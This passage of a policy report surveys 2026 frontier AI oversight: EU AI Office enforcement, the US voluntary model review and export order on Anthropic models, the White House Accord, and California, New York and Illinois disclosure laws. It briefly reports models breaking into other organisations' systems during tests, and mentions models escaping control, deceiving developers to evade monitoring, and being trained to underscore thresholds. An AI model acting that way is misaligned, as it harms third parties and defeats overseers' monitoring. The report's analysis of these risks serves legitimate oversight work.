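The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Not receiving a request therefore doesn't mean that a company had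 satisfied the AI Office.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48. Regnier cites the information companies have had to hand over as evidence that the rules are working, but he has declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell whether the requests have made any model safer. The requests can lead to a formal investigation, but they don't by themselves prove that a company broke the law.

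For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land. These include Meta's Llama 3.1, which was released in 2024 and is above the compute threshold.

### Staff and technical capacity

The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. That is fewer than four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received safety questions, and each company may have several models.

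Before enforcement began, Virkkunen gave a Polish member of the European Parliament somewhat higher numbers. She said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The two sets of figures may come from different months or count different kinds of staff. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people.

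Even with those additions, the office would be small for its task. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

The Commission can make up for some of the shortage with outside experts. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. It is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, and people who work with providers can report violations confidentially through a separate channel. These tips could matter a lot because the office can't examine every model closely.

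### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The delays in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, mostly affect the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The change was widely reported simply as a delay to the AI Act.

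The Omnibus left the duties for frontier models and the powers to enforce them almost unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text, which labels the passages the Omnibus amended, shows no changes to Article 53, the investigative powers in Articles 91 to 93 or the fines in Article 101.

The Omnibus did affect frontier developers in other ways, such as by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists December 2026 as the start of the ban. A developer whose chatbot or image generator broke it could be fined up to the 7% ceiling.

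The amended Act also gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. Article 75a, which the amendments added, allows the office to inspect premises and interview people when overseeing these systems. The same office can therefore examine both a company's model and the chatbot the company builds on it.

### Disagreements inside the EU

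Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose". Virkkunen also thinks they give the EU enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control, and points out that they cover a model's whole life cycle. But four members of the European Parliament see "legislative gaps", according to the AFP report. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

The EU left a gap in liability when it dropped planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers responsible for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says that if a model hacks a website after its provider has sold it, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible. The AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider, but a fine doesn't compensate the website's owner.

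The lawmakers also argue that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. This matters because the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during tests.

Each side can find support in the law. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market, which favours the lawmakers. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories to the Code promise to manage risks both before and after release. The Commission's case is therefore fairly good for a model that the company later releases, but weaker for one that stays in the laboratory. Regnier's condition about the internal market also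 doesn't appear in Article 55. A court may eventually have to settle the matter.

Benifei thinks the Act correctly anticipated AI agents that act outside human control, but he is also concerned about enforcement. He thinks the AI Office needs more technical staff, political backing and independence from pressure. Pandit agrees that it needs more technical staff.

National governments have been cautious about regulating frontier models but have accepted the current powers. During the negotiations in 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties. The governments later approved the Act and the Omnibus, which left the duties for frontier models in place. A committee of their representatives also backed the procedural rules of July 2026, including access to model weights, though its opinion doesn't show where each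 government stood. The Commission has reminded member states to designate their own AI authorities and give them enough resources, since these authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules.

An EU official told AFP anonymously that the EU might also hesitate to use its strongest powers fully against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. The official admitted that the EU could again struggle to get access to a new model, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos after the American export restrictions. The Commission has confronted large American companies under other laws, and in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaking EU competition rules for digital platforms. But losing a frontier model would hurt European businesses much more than a fine would.

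## Voluntary review and emergency orders: the US federal government

Unlike the EU's AI Office, US officials have no clear legal power to demand a frontier model and test it. Since June 2026 they have instead invited developers to submit their most capable models for review. But they can stop a company from supplying a model, and the Commerce Department did so ten days after President Trump ordered the voluntary review.

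### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after AI models became able to find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the models that changed the administration's thinking. In April, a preview of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

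The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the review. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, while CISA helps protect civilian networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's AI testing centre, has only a consultative role.

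These bodies had 60 days to design a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director must consult officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser before setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

Under the order, as published by the White House, government access to a model can last up to 30 days and comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early and can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

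The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September.

The order does not let officials delay a release if they find something alarming. But section 3(c) disclaims any licensing power only for the section on frontier models, and section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws, including export controls. Section 5 also denies companies any new right to sue the government, so a developer could not rely on the order in court if officials mishandled its model.

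In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues that the president could not have gone much further than voluntary review without Congress. He calls it the "legal ceiling" because existing national-security laws provide no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit models.

Companies had already agreed to some government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the testing centre in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, but this overlooks the later agreements. However, the order gave security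 agencies a much larger part in testing.

The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for hackers, and that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. The order provides no new money. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for one in its 2027 budget.

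### The abandoned signing in May

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The May draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. An earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware.

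Little else in the order changed before June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences, both in the section on frontier models. But losing 60 days of access could matter a lot, since the Congressional Research Service warns that reviewers may not have enough time to identify a model's risks.

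Officials in the administration had different priorities. Trump's first AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors. Both had stepped down by November, although Sacks still serves on Trump's technology advisory council, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The agencies that gained most from the order protect banks and government networks from attack. Trump's final version was a compromise that gave those agencies a review but kept it short and voluntary.

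### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework is not classified, but the White House has not published it. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

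Even the companies involved have no copy of the final version. Officials presented it at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. In an earlier Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), they said the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. The order instead bases the designation on cyber capability and doesn't exclude open models. One person familiar with the process told Axios that the government in effect expects developers to recognize a frontier model when they make one.

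The exclusion of open models leaves a large gap. An American company could release an open-weight model as good at hacking as a reviewed closed one, and nobody could recall it afterwards. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. But a voluntary review would probably not have reached those anyway. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to seek.

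Some makers of open models dislike the exclusion for a different reason. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, Fortune reports. Many companies with less advanced models will probably stay outside the framework, and those not invited to the August meeting had no official account of it.

During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Employee access would be limited, and Fortune suggests the limits might apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the company could struggle to fix problems during the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Testing a nearly finished model gives more realistic results but leaves the developer less time to act on them.

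OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the review "productive". Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own highest level of cybersecurity risk. CBS News reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place. The public therefore can't tell whether the reviewers found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

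The framework also has no process for reporting incidents publicly. It doesn't require a developer to tell the public if a model breaks into another organisation's systems during testing, as one of OpenAI's did in July.

Several groups have tried to get the text released. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed it to write its own rules for frontier AI. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for the unclassified documents, including the terms of participation and the names of participants, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined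 to produce key documents.

The White House has a fair argument for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold, but this doesn't justify hiding the terms of participation. Protect Democracy fears that officials could use the process to speed up reviews for companies they favour, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. Outsiders can't check whether the framework prevents this without seeing its text.

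### The export-control order on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department's export order of 12 June 2026 applied to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. TecnoAndroid reported that the government had flagged Mythos 5 as too dangerous to release. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The department relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. Applying this idea to ordinary customers was bolder. It is debatable whether Anthropic exports any technology to customers who use Claude through its servers, because they send questions and receive answers but never get the model's weights.

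Customers everywhere lost access to both models. The department allowed a partial release in late June. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had accepted the conditions in the Commerce Secretary's letter, which covered security, future models and reporting.

These conditions resemble the duties the EU imposes by law on every provider of a model with systemic risk. Anthropic accepted the conditions under much greater pressure, because it was losing the use of its best models while it negotiated. They bind only Anthropic, so a competitor with an equally capable model would not have to meet them.

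OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners without receiving such an order, despite Altman's reservations about the process. According to TecnoAndroid, it also negotiated a private agreement to limit its most advanced models to partners chosen by the government. That would give officials more influence than the executive order, under which the government and the developer choose the partners together.

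The case also affected foreign governments, and the EU had to wait months to test Mythos. The AI Office can now demand access to a model under European law, but the US could ban the developer from granting it. The voluntary framework doesn't clearly solve this problem. Axios reported in August that it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners.

### How voluntary the review is

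A developer can legally refuse to submit a model under the executive order, but lawyers writing for Mondaq think participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could attract national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. The export-control case makes this concern much more concrete.

The framework was not due until August, so in June Anthropic had no agreed test to take and no threshold to stay below. The case therefore does not show that the government punished a company for refusing a review. The government kept all its emergency powers when the framework was finished, though officials might plausibly argue that the June order was an improvised response to a dangerous model and that the framework will make such responses unnecessary.

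Anthropic also had an earlier dispute with the administration. Shortly before the preview of Mythos, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A judge later ruled the blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful, according to TecnoAndroid. Courts can restrain such pressure, but a company may lose months of business first.

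Developers also have reasons other than fear to take part. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the executive order, and a developer may want the NSA's help in finding out what its model can do. OpenAI went further and called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder notes that such rules would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because large companies can afford reviews more easily than small ones and the rules could shut out cheap Chinese models.

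For the few companies at the frontier, the review is therefore voluntary mainly in the legal sense. The government's powers are also uneven, since it needs a company's consent to examine a model but can halt the model's distribution by order. A mandatory review created by Congress could give developers more protection if the law stated what officials may test, when they may block a release and how a company can appeal.

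### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump took a gentler approach on 29 September 2026, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

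"Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. An executive order signed the same day tells federal agencies to use the term in official communications, so the Accord is not limited to future systems that surpass humans.

Under the 308-word Accord, internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release. They should also cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The other three layers of control are the internal team, the outside auditor and an independent board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems.

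No agency supervises the Accord, and it sets no penalties for companies that break it. The National Law Review points out that the Accord also sets no auditor qualifications or testing methods and does not require the results to be published. It does not specify what a board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. A company could apparently receive a report of serious problems, keep it private and still release the model.

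The Biden administration obtained similar promises in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The 2026 Accord differs from those commitments more in content than in signatories, since five of the six companies behind it, all but xAI, had also signed in 2023.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
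|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 6 |
| Testing before release | Internal and external security tests | No specific promise |
| Checks on the company's controls | No audit or board committee | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes, for example watermarks | No |
| Cooperation | Sharing information about risks | Regular meetings to set standards |
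| Legal penalty | None | None |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) promised that independent experts would carry out part of the testing before release. The auditors in the new Accord have the somewhat different job of assessing whether a company's safeguards work. Their audits could reveal more about how a company is run, but a model can still be dangerous when its safeguards work as designed.

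Zuckerberg called the Accord a "significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The best argument for it, made in the National Law Review, is that detailed technical rules go out of date quickly, whereas a requirement to have working controls and independent tests does not. The National Law Review adds that a board committee lets safety staff reach the directors when managers are rushing to release a model.

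David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and gave companies a lot of freedom. He also pointed out that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other, as the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports. At that pace, an annual audit like the ones companies use for their accounts would miss several generations.

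Critics also doubt that the auditors will be independent, because the companies will choose and pay them. According to the Associated Press, developers can already limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under professional standards and legal liability. The Accord has no equivalent standards or liability for AI auditors.

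Even the promise to meet and agree on standards carries a legal risk. Competitors that coordinate may break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly agreeing to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The Accord became somewhat more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories and announced deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor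 on time, but the auditors may start work before the standards exist, and there is no announced date for publishing their findings.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC investigation

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring, so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

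The Force held its first meeting in the last week of October. It is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Relying on existing laws would suit the administration, which wants to avoid new rules.

Ferguson has also opened an FTC investigation into several leading AI companies. The FTC enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and Baker Botts expected it to compel documents and testimony from executives. Unlike the pre-release review, the investigation isn't voluntary. It could also give the Accord some indirect legal force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive.

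Ferguson does not advocate stricter AI laws, though. He has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that smaller competitors can't afford, creating a "moat" for themselves. Trump has also sent mixed signals. He called fears about AI a "hoax" in September, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, but signed an accord about them by the end of that month.

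Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries about the choice of Clayton and Michael. Toh told the Associated Press that it treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, and thinks this makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights lower priorities. The secrecy around the August framework supports part of this criticism, but Ferguson's investigation suggests that the government has not abandoned consumer protection.

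The government's AI testing centre has become less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

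Supporters of the change say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders could previously check the centre's findings through its published reports. Since the centre stopped issuing these reports, outsiders have had to rely on what developers and the White House choose to disclose.

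## Disclosure laws and the dispute over who makes them: US states and Congress

A disclosure law requires a developer to publish its safety plan and report serious incidents, but no authority has to approve the plan or the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier AI, but Congress has not. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws without a vote in Congress, and members of both parties disagree about what federal law should replace them.

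### The duties in California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, is much narrower than a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California Legislature calls its approach "very light-touch". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with legislators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The final version, from March 2026, closely follows California's law. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the third law on 6 July 2026, after the state's House had passed it unanimously, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports.

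All three laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

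Companies above both the compute and the revenue thresholds have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what protections it will apply, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must follow its framework, so a plan that used to be voluntary becomes enforceable. But none of the laws sets a minimum standard of safety, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

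By the day it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. It can black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it has removed and why. Under the text AGORA reproduces, California's Office of Emergency Services also receives a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Officials can read all this, but the laws don't let them test a model or stop a release they think is dangerous.

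New York and Illinois require a company to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while California allows 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, companies should report within five days any theft of weights that amounts to a serious breach. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

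| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

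Some press and legal summaries differ from the legislative texts on these points. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of Illinois's incident reporting and whistleblower rules, but the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not delay either until then. Mondaq lists whistleblower protection as a duty in all three states, but New York's amended RAISE Act contains none.

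New York gives officials the most room to add duties. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further reporting rules, and the companies it supervises pay its running costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming the developer's main owners and contacts. The New York State Senate text does not require the statement to include anything about whether the model is safe, though the filing requirement resembles a licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

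### Audits, whistleblowers and enforcement

Illinois is the first state to require an annual outside audit. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as under the White House Accord, but the law sets conditions that the Accord lacks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the findings, and the auditor must have experience with frontier safety specialists. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

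The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

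Employees are often the only people who can tell that a published plan doesn't match what a company does. California protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Illinois's main protections cover only staff whose job involves the risk of critical incidents, but the state's general whistleblower law bars retaliation against any employee who reports a violation in good faith. Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors each quarter.

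The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, far below the EU's ceiling of 3%. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalties, and a victim can't sue a company for breaking the disclosure rules. Bad publicity would probably hurt a company more than the fine, especially if the company had misled the public about how dangerous its model was.

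Of the three laws, only California's was in force in 2026, so no other state could yet have brought a case. Outsiders can't easily judge how well California's law has worked, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary of them until 2027. The Attorney General, who enforces the penalties according to Morrison Foerster (2025), must start publishing a similar summary of employees' reports that year.

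The laws already influence companies outside these states. A company that must publish a safety plan in California has little reason to withhold it elsewhere. The three states have about 20% of the US population but, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40% of the country's AI market. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and on the day the state's House passed it, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

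### The federal campaign against state laws

The main dispute in American AI policy since mid-2025 has been over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would have been the simplest way to give the industry a single set of rules. Supporters put such a ban into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. States whose AI laws are deemed "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

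Two months later the White House intervened against a Republican's bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who had worked at Google, had proposed HB 286, with rules much like California's: a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, and a right for whistleblowers to sue. The bill would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a June primary.

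In a legislative framework on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework also called for protecting children and intellectual property, preventing censorship and keeping electricity costs down. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection".

The Federal Trade Commission took up the campaign on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to the statement, federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado's 2024 law covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier models. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over it, but in May, before any court ruled, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement.

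### Can an executive order or an agency override a state law?

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can expressly displace state rules by statute, or a court can find that a state rule is invalid because it conflicts with a federal statute. An executive order only instructs federal officials. It can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but they still have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law.

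Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, has made this argument at each step. He wrote in December 2025 that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The administration can reply that it doesn't claim to eliminate any with the order, since the task force must win its cases and a state can keep its law if it gives up the broadband money.

The FTC's proposed policy statement takes a more ambitious position, relying on the idea that a state AI law can conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Federal agencies can sometimes do so through binding regulations if Congress has given them that power. But a policy statement mainly announces how an agency reads the law, and judges don't have to agree with that reading.

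The theory also applies poorly to disclosure laws, because a developer can publish a safety framework for California while obeying the federal ban on deceptive business practices. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The government would have a better case against a state that made a company change what its model tells users. By late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling, so the administration had achieved more through pressure, as in Utah, than through legal argument.

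### What the federal bills would let Washington do

Congress could settle the legal question with a statute. The main proposals differ in how much power they would give federal officials and how much of the state laws they would keep.

| Proposal | New federal powers or duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Audits of the leading developers twice a year | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development |
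| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports; emergency orders to suspend a model | No new state duties in these areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits of AI that helps build new AI | Stricter state laws survive |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft meant to cover much of AI policy. It would have written existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026) and extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

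House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, even though one of their own members had helped write it, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze, predicting that technology companies would use it in court to attack other state laws.

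On 23 July the same two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would require critical incidents to be reported within 24 hours, a shorter deadline than the normal one in any of the three states. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would cover models still in development or used only inside the company. It would give officials a clearer legal basis for acting in an emergency than the export controls they used against Anthropic in June.

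Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for companies that use AI.

Trahan published an outline on 19 November that turns this clause into "floor preemption". Federal law would become the minimum, and states could keep stricter rules. If Congress required incident reports within 24 hours, for example, that deadline would replace California's 15-day limit, but a state with a 12-hour limit could keep it. Applying this would be harder if a state law were stricter in some ways and looser in others. If Illinois had tougher rules than Congress for auditors but a slower deadline for incidents, officials or judges would have to decide whether to compare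 whole laws or individual duties. The full text might settle this, but Trahan had not released it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The states have already reduced some of the duplication that worries the industry. Each of the three laws provides for officials to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least equivalent to their own, although Illinois also requires the federal regime to include independent audits. With such a rule in place, a company could meet one standard without Congress overriding any state law.

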